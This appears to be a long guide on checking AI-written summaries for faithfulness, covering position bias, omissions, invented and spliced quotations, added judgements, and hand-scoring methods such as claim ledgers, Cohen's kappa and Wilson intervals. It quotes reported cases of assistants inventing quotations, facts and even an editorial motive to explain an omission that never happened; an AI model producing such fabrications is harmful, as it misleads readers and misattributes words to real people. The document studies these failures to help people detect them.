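Elaraby and Litman found this pattern in the legal summaries. The models drew most heavily on the start and end of each opinion, while the human summaries did not consistently favor any part. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Without extra training, every model it tested tended to miss evidence from the middle of long documents, even with a query specifying what the summary was for. In all but one of the collections, the human-written summaries drew evenly on the whole text.

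Newer models have largely overcome a related weakness, which is that their accuracy in answering questions depended on where the answer appeared in the text. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document from first place to last. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 percentage points with position, and models that reason at length before answering varied even less. Position can matter more in other languages, and two DeepSeek models varied by about 6 points in Arabic. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle.

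Summaries may still have this problem. A model might find any fact in the middle of an article when a question with one correct answer specifies what to look for, yet rarely include such facts in a summary, where it has to choose what matters. The studies that measured summaries of text used older or smaller models, so the size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain.

Asking for a longer summary may not help. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) had models summarise several videos at once. In one setting, raising the requested length from two sentences per video to six nearly doubled the gap in coverage between the middle videos and those at either end. The models used more of the extra length for the first and last videos. This result may not hold for articles, but a longer summary still needs a check for gaps.

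The one-line descriptions make this check quick. The checker ticks each part of the article that appears in the summary, then looks for long runs of unticked parts. It does little harm if the summary skipped several scenes that all illustrate the same point, but if the skipped parts include a counterclaim or its rebuttal, the summary may have changed the argument.

### A Buddhist dialogue

In some texts, the argument depends on the form. In the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist work, a Greek king named Milinda debates a monk named Nagasena. A list of the doctrines they discuss would leave out the questions that prompted each answer and any sign of whether the king was persuaded.

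The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* describes a test of ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot on the first of the work's seven books. ChatGPT sorted the material into themes and left out the past-life connection between the king and the monk. Claude retold four of the stories in short paragraphs. Copilot wrote mainly about the book's purpose and background and omitted most of the story.

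The past life is the most important omission for the story's logic, because without this karmic tie, a reader may think the two men met by chance. Such ties are common in Buddhist texts. The essay also criticises all three tools for leaving out an unnamed female follower, the only woman with an active part in the story. That omission matters to a historian of women in Buddhism, but it wouldn't mislead most readers about the story.

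When Copilot compared its summary with the original, it reported that the summary "captures the theme but omits almost all narrative substance". It still didn't mention the woman. A model's list of its own omissions can therefore be useful but incomplete.

The test is weak evidence of how the tools would handle the debate itself, because the first book mostly covers what happened before the debate. The test also ran each tool only once. The debate would be closer to a published interview, where a summary can mislead by separating answers from questions. If an interviewer asks a minister why she hid a report and she replies that she never saw it, a summary that says "the minister hid a report" presents the question's premise as fact. The checker should keep each question and its answer together as one part.

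### When a different order is better

A summary doesn't have to follow the article's order. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) treats some orders as more usual than others but requires none, so evidence can come after the claim it supports. The inverted pyramid puts the conclusion first, which suits a reader who has only 30 seconds. The summary "Rent, not the bypass, emptied the high street" reverses the essay's order but reports its argument correctly.

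Reordering can also make a complicated story easier to follow. If a feature moves from 1986 to 2019 and then back to 1991, most readers will be better off with a chronological summary.

But sometimes the order is part of the point. If an essay describes how its writer came to abandon a belief, a summary that gives only the final belief leaves out the essay's subject. Hindsight can cause a similar problem in summaries of investigations. Suppose an article shows that an official approved a bridge in March and that engineers discovered a crack in June. "The official approved a cracked bridge" is accurate, but it makes her look reckless. The summary can still start with the crack, as long as it says that nobody knew about it when she approved the bridge.

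The best order also depends on whether the reader plans to read the article. A summary for someone choosing what to read can state the question and hold back a surprise ending, but someone who will read only the summary needs the ending.

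## Checking for additions: invented quotations, judgements and flourishes

In most of the checks so far, the checker starts with something in the article and compares it with the summary. These checks can easily miss an addition, which is anything in the summary that the article doesn't contain or support, because no passage in the article leads the checker to it. To find additions, the checker has to start with the summary.

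### How to run the check

The checker reads the summary before the article and marks every quotation, adjective, motive and claim that something is significant, along with the closing line. Names and numbers need marking too, though most people check those anyway. Someone who has just finished the article is more likely to miss additions. "A bitter dispute" may seem familiar to a reader who remembers a dispute, even if the writer never called it bitter.

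The checker then looks for each marked item in the article. For a quotation, the checker searches for a few words from the beginning and a few from the end, because the two halves may come from different places. For an adjective, the checker looks for the same word, an equivalent, or facts that plainly justify it. A summary can call a 14-hour shift "long" even if the writer didn't. For a closing line, the checker looks for the part of the article it condenses. If the checker can't find one, the line is probably an addition.

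Additions fall into four kinds, shown here with the feature about the mill town.

| Kind of addition | Line in the summary | What the article contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The mill employed 400 people. | No figure for the workforce |
| Invented or altered quotation | "They wanted us gone," the foreman said. | His belief that the owners wanted the mill to fail, in other words |
| Editorialisation | The owners callously closed the mill. | The closure, with no judgement of it |
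| Decorative phrase | The town's story is a powerful reminder of what communities can lose. | Nothing similar |

The EBU's toolkit has categories for the first three but not for decorative phrases, although its entries on inappropriate and over-confident tone would cover some of them.

### Invented facts

Apple's iPhones produced some of the best-known invented facts in news summaries. In late 2024 the phones began to condense notifications from news apps, and the summaries looked as if they came from the news organisations. One, under the BBC's name, falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Apple withdrew the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, after complaints from the BBC and others, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

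Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a false notification that is easy to compare with its source. It turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". Other false notifications are harder to explain. One named the winner of the world darts championship hours before the competition began, according to SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*.

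These cases are weak evidence of how current assistants summarise a feature. Apple's system worked from very short texts and, as Willison understood it, used a small model that ran on the phone. But the Netanyahu error described a real process as one stage further along than it was, which could happen with a text of any length. A checker can look for the same change wherever an article describes a plan, an offer or a charge. For example, a summary might change "prosecutors considered charging her" to "prosecutors charged her".

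The feature later returned, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports. Anyone who turns it on for news now sees a warning, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*, that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". The warning is honest, but it doesn't help a reader work out which notifications are wrong.

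AI tools can also invent motives. In the Columbia Journalism Review essay about getting news from ChatGPT, the writer asked whether The New York Times had covered an Iowa bill on transgender rights. ChatGPT answered that it hadn't and, when asked why, replied that the paper would cover a Midwestern bill only if the bill "set a major precedent". The story was on the paper's homepage, so ChatGPT had made up an editorial policy to explain an omission that hadn't happened.

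### Altered and invented quotations

Of the 2,709 answers in the EBU study, 1,053 included a direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant problem with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. Based on the published figures, it was roughly 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. The study counted answers, which may each contain several quotations, so the share of individual quotations with a problem could be lower.

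When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, the answer included three faulty quotations. Two of them, attributed to the Unite union and the city council, appeared nowhere in the cited sources. The third reworded a remark by Sharon Graham, Unite's general secretary, about pay cuts of up to £8,000.

| Perplexity's quotation | Graham's words in the BBC article |
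|---|---|
| "cannot withstand" | "can't afford to have" |
| "drastic pay reductions" | "savage pay cuts" |
| "without any compensation" | "with no mitigation" |

This would be a tolerable paraphrase without the quotation marks. As a quotation, it makes Graham sound blander than she is, because "savage" is an accusation and "drastic" is closer to a measurement. It also changes her complaint slightly, since compensation usually means money, while mitigation could be anything that softens the cut.

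Other alterations did more damage. In an answer to the German broadcaster ZDF, Perplexity gave a quotation in which the criteria for Türkiye to join the EU "remain unmet". ZDF had correctly quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". The change turned Parliament's refusal to bargain over the criteria into a comment on Türkiye's progress.

Sometimes an AI summary puts quotation marks in the wrong place. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that word, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought this probably caused the mistake. Features often use such partial quotations, so the checker should compare where the quotation marks open and close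 in the summary and in the article.

Under the toolkit's rule, full and partial quotations should match the source's words exactly. A summary can reasonably shorten a quotation if it marks the cut, and a translated quotation can only match in meaning. Tidying someone's grammar doesn't justify breaking the rule, since the summary can paraphrase them without quotation marks instead.

### Two lawyers in one quotation

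A quotation can be false even if each half is nearly right. In the Columbia Journalism Review essay, the writer asked ChatGPT for direct quotations from lawyers for Mahmoud Khalil, the Palestinian activist held by US immigration officers. ChatGPT attributed this one to an unnamed lawyer: "This is completely unprecedented. It doesn't make any sense."

ChatGPT made this quotation by joining remarks from two lawyers, changing a word and leaving out both names. Ramzi Kassem said "This is absolutely unprecedented" at a press conference on 12 March 2025, and Amy Greer said "It doesn't make any sense" in an NPR interview the next day. In the joined version, Greer's "it" refers to what Kassem called unprecedented, which may not be what she meant.

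A search for the second half would have found a genuine quotation, so the checker should search for both ends and confirm that the same person said them on the same occasion. An article with fifteen speakers has many quotations that could be spliced this way.

ChatGPT also gave a quotation, supposedly from The Guardian, in which a lawyer said the government had clearly violated Khalil's First Amendment rights. The article contained no such line. It did quote Khalil's lawyers, by name, as saying he had felt "as though he was being kidnapped". Readers would expect a lawyer to say something like the invented quotation, so they would have no reason to doubt it.

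AI tools can splice events as well as words. The Sacramento Bee used an AI tool from its owner, McClatchy, to produce an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a former member of Congress. One sentence combined different women's experiences, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The reporters who had written the original piece reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. Knowing the material well is evidently not enough to catch such errors, and may even make a blend of two true accounts harder to spot.

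### When a paraphrase gains quotation marks

Journalists have published false quotations after relying on AI summaries. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, describes several cases. In the clearest, The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as saying that politicians who switch parties were "turncoats" who "should resign their seats tonight". The words were an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation.

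The corrected article quotes a speech in which Poilievre said that voters "should be able to petition to throw them out". He was proposing a new power, whereas the invented version has him demanding immediate resignations. He also did not use the word "turncoats" in that speech, according to the paper's correction, which appeared more than two weeks after the article and is reproduced by Willison (2026).

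A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica wanted exact passages from an engineer's blog post. One AI tool wouldn't process the post, so he pasted it into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases in his notes and published them as the engineer's words. The site fired him, and its rules now forbid using AI to extract or summarise anything that a reporter then attributes to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

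Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used three chatbots to summarise reports and wrote blog posts from the summaries. The Dutch newspaper NRC found quotations it couldn't verify in 15 of his 53 posts. He said he should have presented them as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation of what people had said. So the chatbots may not have been responsible for every change.

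A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article, but the article never reached the tool, which made up the results. The paper removed seven paragraphs. The same thing could happen to a reader who gives a chatbot only a link to a paywalled page. It's worth first asking the model for a small detail from the middle of the article, to see whether it has the text.

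These cases are known because someone noticed them, so they can't show how often such errors happen. They do show that a quotation in an AI summary needs checking, however convincing it sounds. Anyone who wants to repeat it should copy it from the article.

### Publishers' summaries of their own articles

AI tools can add material even when a publisher builds them to work from its own reporting. In December 2025, The Washington Post launched podcasts that AI generated from its journalism. Within 48 hours, staff had reported invented quotations and inserted commentary, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. In some cases, the podcast had presented a source's words as the paper's own position.

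Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported that between 68% and 84% of scripts had failed in the Post's three rounds of internal tests before release. Testers judged whether each script was publishable and were told to fail any they were unsure about, so the share with an actual addition was probably lower. The internal reviewers concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The Post released the podcasts anyway, labelled as a test version, and a spokesperson described this as the normal way to develop a digital product.

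*The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary summarising, in which AI wrote the site's "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the site's guardrails. The jokes mentioned in the title also matter for this check. A tabloid may well want funny summaries, but a reader who finds a joke in a summary of someone else's article will probably attribute it to that article's writer.

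### Judgements the article doesn't make

Editorialisation means adding a judgement or point of view. The EBU study looked for it only where readers might attribute it to the broadcaster, and found 141 significant cases in the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's journalism. That is a rate of 6% overall, and Gemini's was 11%. The study didn't count opinions added to other answers, so its figures don't show how often assistants editorialise in general.

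In many of the cases, the AI added only an adjective or two. In an answer to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, ChatGPT wrote that Donald Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed, methods" to set tariffs. It cited RTBF, which had used neither word. Perplexity's answer to ZDF called Trump's formula "politically motivated", a description that was not in the two ZDF articles it cited. Many economists might agree with both descriptions, but a reader would take them for the broadcasters' own views.

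The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected even to the word "positive", which ChatGPT had used to describe steps against climate change. NOS argued that some people would see those steps as inadequate or harmful. This is strict, but reasonable for an organisation that has to be impartial. In a summary of an essay that praises those steps, "positive" would fairly reflect the writer's opinion, so it would not be an addition.

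A harder case is an added word that fits the writer's view but goes further. Suppose the essay about the high street blames landlords for raising rents but never insults them, and the summary refers to "greedy landlords". The writer might like the phrase but may have deliberately avoided it. An essay that sticks to the rent figures persuades readers in a different way from one that attacks people's characters. The summary can report the writer's criticism, but it shouldn't make it harsher.

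The closing lines of AI answers need particular care. ChatGPT ended an answer to Radio France by saying that Trump had justified his tariffs with "exaggerated figures and a controversial calculation method". The line had no source, but because nearly everything above it came from Radio France, it looked like the broadcaster's verdict. The BBC had the impression that there were fewer opinionated conclusions in its second round of tests than in its first.

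### Phrases that tell the reader what to feel

Decorative phrases are the easiest additions to miss because they have so little content. If a summary ends by calling the mill town's story "a powerful reminder of what communities can lose", a checker has no name or number to look up, and hardly anyone would disagree. But the phrase makes the story sound solemn when the writer may have found it infuriating or absurd. It also takes up space that could have gone to hedges and attributions.

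Models probably write such lines because many articles and essays end with them. After several paragraphs about a struggling town, for example, a sentence about resilience is likely.

Claims of significance are part decoration and part judgement. When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE asked what the French politician Marine Le Pen had done, ChatGPT answered that her situation "represents a turning point in French politics". The EBU lists this as an example of over-confidence because the claim was unattributed, but doesn't say whether any of the sources had made it. Calling something a turning point is a prediction, even if it reads like background, because nobody can tell whether it was one until they see what follows. If an article's writer or a quoted historian makes the claim, the summary can include it and name them; otherwise, the phrase should be removed.

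Headings can also give a false impression. The Columbia Journalism Review writer asked ChatGPT for an overview of a statement by the American Civil Liberties Union, and got three bulleted "key excerpts" that together made up the entire three-sentence statement. ChatGPT had only added bullets, but the heading implied that it had picked out the important parts.

Sentence patterns can add content too. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an opinion article by an academic who had used Copilot to summarise 40,000 words of her own writing as a basis for early drafts. Tobitt reports that the newspaper saw signs of AI in the article's groups of three and short sentences of the form "It is not this. It is that." The academic said she had written the article with AI, and that this was very different from AI writing it.

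Groups of three and "not just" phrases are common in human writing, and neither proves that anything is wrong. But a summary may add an item to complete a group of three. If the article says that the town lost jobs and homes when the mill closed, and the summary says it lost "jobs, homes and hope", "hope" was added for rhythm. Similarly, "The mill was not just a workplace" implies that someone thought it was only a workplace. The checker should look for each list item separately in the article and check who, if anyone, holds the view that the summary denies.

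The checker can test a suspicious phrase by deleting it and asking whether a reader would then know less about the article. If not, the phrase can stay deleted.

### True background that isn't in the article

Some additions are true and useful. An article written for Canadians may never explain who Pierre Poilievre is, and a summary for readers elsewhere is better if it calls him the Conservative leader. A clause that only identifies a person, a place or an abbreviation doesn't need to be labelled as an addition, because no reader will think the journalist discovered it.

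Background needs more care when it affects how readers judge the article. Suppose the feature about the mill says nothing about the owners' later careers, but the model could add that a court convicted one of them of fraud in 1995. The conviction may be relevant, but including it would make the foreman's suspicion look much stronger than it does in the article. The summary should leave it out or put it in a separate, sourced note, such as "Not in the article: one owner was convicted of fraud in 1995".

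The same kind of note works for facts that have changed. Copilot gave the Canadian broadcaster CBC a figure of 30 for NATO's membership. It took the number accurately from a 2023 article, but NATO had 32 members by the time of the answer. A summary of that article should keep the 30 and add a note with the current number.

A model's claim that a fact is widely known is a poor guide to whether the fact needs a source. When NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini replied that the answer was "widely known" and didn't need a link to an article. The identity of the Pope is also widely known, but in late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that it was Francis, who had died in April, and Copilot's answer even included the date of his death.

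AI tools can also add unsourced or false details about people's lives. When CBC asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Perplexity also named five of his children, without giving a source. CBC's evaluator pointed out that only rumour and speculation about Putin's family have ever been public, and that readers might think the names came from CBC. In 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken printed a feature about an author with an AI-generated fact box that got his prizes and books wrong. The paper had a tool that drew on its own archive, but someone had used a general chatbot instead, and nobody had checked the result.

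The background an AI tool adds can even come from another writer. A freelance critic for The New York Times used an AI tool on a draft book review, and the tool added material from The Guardian's review of the same book. He didn't notice, and the paper stopped working with him. A summary of an article about a well-known book or event could include another journalist's phrases in the same way. If a striking phrase in a summary isn't in the article, a web search may show who wrote it.

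## Scoring a summary by hand

The checks so far produce a list of faults, which is enough to decide whether to trust one summary. Comparing two summaries or two AI tools requires a fault rate, because six faults in seven statements is far worse than six in forty.

### Building a claim ledger

A claim ledger is a table of an article's claims that records who holds each one and how certain it is. The checker builds it from the article alone:

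1. List the claims. In a short passage the checker can list them all. A long feature may contain hundreds, so the list has to stop at the main twenty or thirty, including the conclusion and anything that limits or reverses it.
2. Write each claim as a sentence that makes sense by itself, with names in place of "he" and "it".
3. Record who makes the claim and whether that person presents it as possible, as likely or as a flat statement.
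4. Note the paragraph, so that anyone can find the claim again.

The checker looks for each claim in the summary only after finishing the ledger. Someone who builds the ledger with the summary in mind tends to pick claims that the summary contains, which inflates the summary's coverage score.

This conflicts with the advice to read the summary before the article when looking for additions. If two people are working together, one can build the ledger while the other marks suspicious phrases in the summary. Someone working alone can mark the summary, put it away for a day and then build the ledger.

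### A worked example

Suppose an article about the closure of a lido, an outdoor swimming pool, contains this passage:

> The lido on Weir Road opened in 1936. Ducks now live in the deep end and are said to be forming a residents' association. Ruth Penhale, the council leader, says repairs would have cost £2 million. Sam Okoro, the lido's last manager, says the council ignored his reports of a leak. He says it wanted the land for flats. The leak may have started in the hard frost of 2018. Losing the pool has probably hit older swimmers hardest. Lena Marsh, a local doctor, says several of her patients have given up exercise. The lido did lose £90,000 in its last year. Even so, a cheaper repair could perhaps have saved it.

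An AI tool summarises it like this:

> The council ignored reports of a leak at the Weir Road lido and wanted the land for flats. The leak started in the frost of 2018. Losing the pool has hit older swimmers hardest, and a local doctor says several of her patients have given up exercise. The lido lost £90,000 in its last year. Its closure is a warning to every town that takes its past for granted.

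The passage makes ten claims. Four have a named source, three have a hedge and three are plain statements by the writer.

| No. | Claim | Who makes it | Certainty | In the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lido opened in 1936. | The writer | Flat statement | Omitted |
| 2 | Ducks live in the deep end. | The writer | Flat statement | Omitted |
| 3 | Repairs would have cost £2 million. | Penhale | Flat statement | Omitted |
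| 4 | The council ignored reports of a leak. | Okoro | Flat statement | Kept without Okoro |
| 5 | The council wanted the land for flats. | Okoro | Flat statement | Kept without Okoro |
| 6 | The leak started in the frost of 2018. | The writer | Possible | Kept without "may" |
| 7 | Losing the pool has hit older swimmers hardest. | The writer | Likely | Kept without "probably" |
| 8 | Several of Marsh's patients have given up exercise. | Marsh | Flat statement | Kept, with "a local doctor says" |
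| 9 | The lido lost £90,000 in its last year. | The writer | Flat statement | Kept |
| 10 | A cheaper repair could have saved the lido. | The writer | Possible | Omitted |
| – | The closure is a warning to every town that takes its past for granted. | Nobody in the article | – | Added |

The summary therefore contains seven statements, six from the article and one of its own. The checker can now work out five scores.

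| Score | What to divide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Article claims in the summary ÷ all article claims | 6/10 (60%) |
| Attribution kept | Attributed claims that still have their source ÷ attributed claims in the summary | 1/3 (33%) |
| Hedges kept | Hedged claims that still have their hedge ÷ hedged claims in the summary | 0/2 (0%) |
| Additions | Statements not in the article ÷ all statements in the summary | 1/7 (14%) |
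| Fully faithful | Statements with the right content, source and certainty ÷ all statements in the summary | 2/7 (29%) |

The attribution score is out of three, although the article has four attributed claims, because the summary omits Penhale's estimate and the coverage score already reflects that omission. In a real article, many claims have both a source and a hedge, such as "Okoro thinks the leak may have started in 2018", and count towards the score for each.

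The two fully faithful statements are the doctor's and the one about the £90,000. Six of the seven statements would be fully faithful if the summary had seven more words: "A former manager says" at the start, "may have" before "started" and "probably" before "hit". Coverage would still be 6/10.

The checker shouldn't average the five scores. A summary containing only the doctor's claim would keep all its attributions and add nothing, but would cover only a tenth of the passage. An average would also let high coverage make up for accusations stated as fact.

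### Logging the joke and the concession

The passage also contains a joke and a concession, which go in a separate log.

| In the article | What the writer means | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The ducks are said to be forming a residents' association. | The pool has stood unused for a long time. | Omitted |
| The lido did lose money, but a cheaper repair could perhaps have saved it. | The closure may have been avoidable despite the losses. | The loss kept, the main point omitted |

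The words "are said to be" look like an attribution, so a hurried checker might list the ducks' association as an eleventh claim. The summary would then lose marks if it omitted the association and gain marks if it reported it as fact.

The ledger scores one statement at a time, so it misses broken links between statements. The £90,000 loss counts as fully faithful because the article states it in the same terms, without a hedge. But the writer concedes the loss only to argue that the lido might have survived anyway. A reader of the summary may well conclude that the writer thinks the pool was too expensive to keep. Over many summaries, the checker can also keep totals from the log, such as the number of jokes presented as literal statements.

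### Choosing the raters

An article's author knows what each passage means, including the jokes and anything left unsaid. *Reading Subtext* had writers rate summaries of their own stories for this reason. But authors also remember interviews they left out of the article, and they may count the loss of a favourite scene as an error. Authors are most useful for the log of jokes and concessions.

A journalist who had no part in the article is probably the best choice for the ledger. Journalists distinguish claims from their sources every day and are more likely than most readers to notice that a missing "he says" has turned an accusation into a statement of fact.

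A lay reader who hasn't seen the article can show what impression the summary leaves. Asking them questions about the article and comparing their answers with the ledger works better than asking whether the summary was misleading. For the lido, a good question is "Who says the council wanted the land for flats?", which nobody can answer from the summary alone. Readers can't easily tell whether a summary misled them, because they haven't seen the article and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) found, in an experiment with user reviews, that AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them so, and that the summaries swayed many participants who were sceptical of them.

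### Whole summaries or single statements

A rater can grade the whole summary or grade each statement. A single grade is quicker, and it can reflect the overall impression a summary leaves, as when a summary of a doctor's profile lists the accusations against her but omits the inquiry that cleared her. But it doesn't show where the fault is, and two raters may give the same low grade for different reasons.

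The choice also changes the error rate. Suppose each statement independently has a 5% chance of being faulty. A summary with seven statements then has a 30% chance of containing at least one fault (1 − 0.95⁷), and one with twenty has a 64% chance. The error rate per statement is the same in both, but a study that counts faulty summaries will make the longer one look about twice as bad. The EBU's 45% was a rate for whole answers, so it isn't comparable with a rate for single statements.

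For most purposes it makes sense to grade each statement in the summary, then ask whether someone who had read only the summary would describe the article wrongly.

### Measuring agreement between two raters

A single rater's scores may reflect that person's habits. A second rater lets the checker see how much the scores depend on who gave them. Both raters should work from the same ledger. If each builds a separate one, their coverage scores will differ because they chose or split the claims differently. One person might split "The lido lost £90,000 in its last year" into two claims, that it lost money and how much.

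The raters should work separately, without knowing which tool wrote which summary. Each should see the summaries in a different order, so that fatigue or growing strictness doesn't affect the same summaries for every rater. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a study of what language models repeat about bushfires after training on misleading posts, followed this procedure. Two annotators labelled 240 texts, each in a different shuffled order and without knowing how the researchers had trained each model, and they agreed on every label.

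Those labels were easy to assign, such as whether a text said that people had been arrested for arson. Judgements about wording are harder. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source had referred to a lack of "preparation". RTVE's evaluator called this "a very relevant nuance", but another rater could reasonably let it pass.

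The percentage of cases on which raters agree is a poor measure when faults are rare. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 statements as faulty, but only 5 are the same ones. They also agree that 85 are sound, so they agree on 90%. Yet if each had picked 10 statements at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

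A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. No natural cutoff makes κ good enough, but the 0.44 in this example means each rater missed or disputed half the faults the other found. That is too much disagreement to support a claim that one tool is slightly better than another.

The raters should record their scores separately before discussing them, because κ measures agreement between independent scores. They can then settle differences by checking the article or asking a third person. If most disagreements concern one kind of fault, the instructions for it are probably unclear.

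### How many summaries to score

One summary can't show how a tool usually behaves. The lido summary dropped both hedges, but a tool that keeps half of all hedges would do that a quarter of the time.

To estimate a tool's rate, the checker adds up the results from many summaries and works out a margin of error. Suppose 6 of 100 summaries contain a serious fault. A common method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well:

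(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.06), n is the number of summaries (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 3% to 12%, so the tool's true rate could be half of what the test found, or double. If a rival tool had 12 faults in 100 summaries, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. With 24 faults in 400 summaries, which is still 6%, the interval is about 4% to 9%. Even a tool with no faults in a test of 30 summaries could have a true fault rate of around 10%.

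These calculations assume that each summary is a separate piece of evidence. A hundred summaries with seven statements each provide 700 statements, but faults tend to cluster, because an article full of rumours creates many chances to drop an attribution. A checker who scores twenty summaries of each of five articles learns a lot about those articles but little about journalism in general. When time is limited, adding articles is usually better than scoring more summaries of the same one.

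### The "according to the article" test

The simplest test that researchers and newsrooms use to rate AI text is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The rater puts "According to the article" in front of a statement and asks whether the result is true. More formally, a statement s, read at time t, is attributable to a source text P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

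Raters first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context, and apply the test only if they can. A rater can't check "He was 25 years old" on its own. But if it follows a question about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, which the rater can check against his date of birth and the album's release date.

The time matters because a statement like "Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true only after a certain date. It also matters when a summary of an old article repeats "last year" or "next month".

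Raters sometimes need arithmetic or background knowledge to check a statement against its source. One of the paper's examples gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The statement that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes passes, but the rater has to add up the figures and know that these three films are the trilogy. This is a useful precedent for scoring summaries, which often combine figures from different paragraphs.

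Rashkin and colleagues tried the method on answers to questions, summaries and descriptions of tables, and trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement. The test measures whether a text is faithful to its source and doesn't check whether the source is true. They use "attribution" to mean only that a source document supports a statement, regardless of who is speaking in the document.

"According to the article, the council wanted the land for flats" therefore sounds acceptable to anyone who remembers reading it there, although strictly the claim is Okoro's. If raters accept such attributions, four of the seven lido statements pass, compared with two in the ledger. Asking raters whether the writer vouches for the statement or only reports that someone else made it fixes this. The test also can't measure coverage, because it only checks statements that appear in the summary.

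### The EBU's list of failures

The EBU toolkit sorts errors in AI answers into 38 types. Eight concern accuracy, four quotations, three context, two the separation of opinion from fact, one editorialisation, 14 sourcing, and six the assistant's general behaviour. One answer can have several types of error.

The toolkit has no scoring formula, so it works best as a set of labels for faults found with a ledger. It and the AIS test would treat the faults in the lido summary as follows.

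| Fault | "According to the article" | EBU toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Okoro's claim about the council's motive, without Okoro | Passes on a loose reading | Opinion not marked as opinion |
| "May" and "probably" missing | Fails | No type of its own; over-confident tone is closest |
| A warning to every town | Fails | Inappropriate editorialisation |
| The loss without the point it limits | Passes | Significant viewpoint omitted |

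The toolkit has no type for lost hedges, which is surprising because its description of a good answer includes conveying the right level of certainty. For use on long articles, it needs one, and another for jokes taken literally. Most of the sourcing types are unnecessary, since summarizing one supplied article doesn't involve choosing links.

The toolkit also combines faithfulness with truth, counting an answer as inaccurate if it conflicts with either known facts or the source it cites. A ledger has to record them separately. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Perplexity answered 25 years, although he had been prime minister for four of them. LRT's evaluator thought a source might have caused the mistake by mentioning that Putin had ruled for 25 years. If so, the answer was both false and unfaithful to the source, because ruling isn't the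 same as being president.

### Comparing AI summaries with human ones

Another approach is to compare the AI summary with one written by a person. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, led such a test and describes it in *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). The team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in three places in the United States. They used six prompts, three for summaries of about 200 words and three for about 500, and ran each prompt five times because the tools' answers varied slightly.

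The team had also written its own summaries. The short summaries from every tool except Gemini were better than the human ones, with more facts and almost no invented material. The long AI summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions and more invented material than the short AI summaries. Each human summary took three to four hours to write, and each AI summary took about a minute.

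"Half the facts" refers to the overlap with the facts that one team chose. It doesn't mean a coverage of 50%, because the AI summaries may have contained other facts. For example, a human summary of the lido passage might keep claims 3, 5, 8 and 10. The AI summary has two of those four, so it would score half by this method, although it covers six of the passage's ten claims.

A human summary is still a useful benchmark because it shows how much fits into the space. If a careful person can cover only 12 of a feature's 20 main claims in 150 words, a tool that covers 11 is doing well. The repeated runs are also worth copying, because a tool that drops an attribution in one run out of five has a different problem from one that drops it every time.

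The other criteria suit a buyer's guide better than a faithfulness score. The team rated clarity, accuracy, consistency and ease of use, among other things, but did not score attribution or hedges separately. Minutes and transcripts also contain few jokes or late reversals. The results are more than a year old, and the models in all four tools are out of date, but they still support scoring short and long summaries separately.

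### Grading faults by their effect

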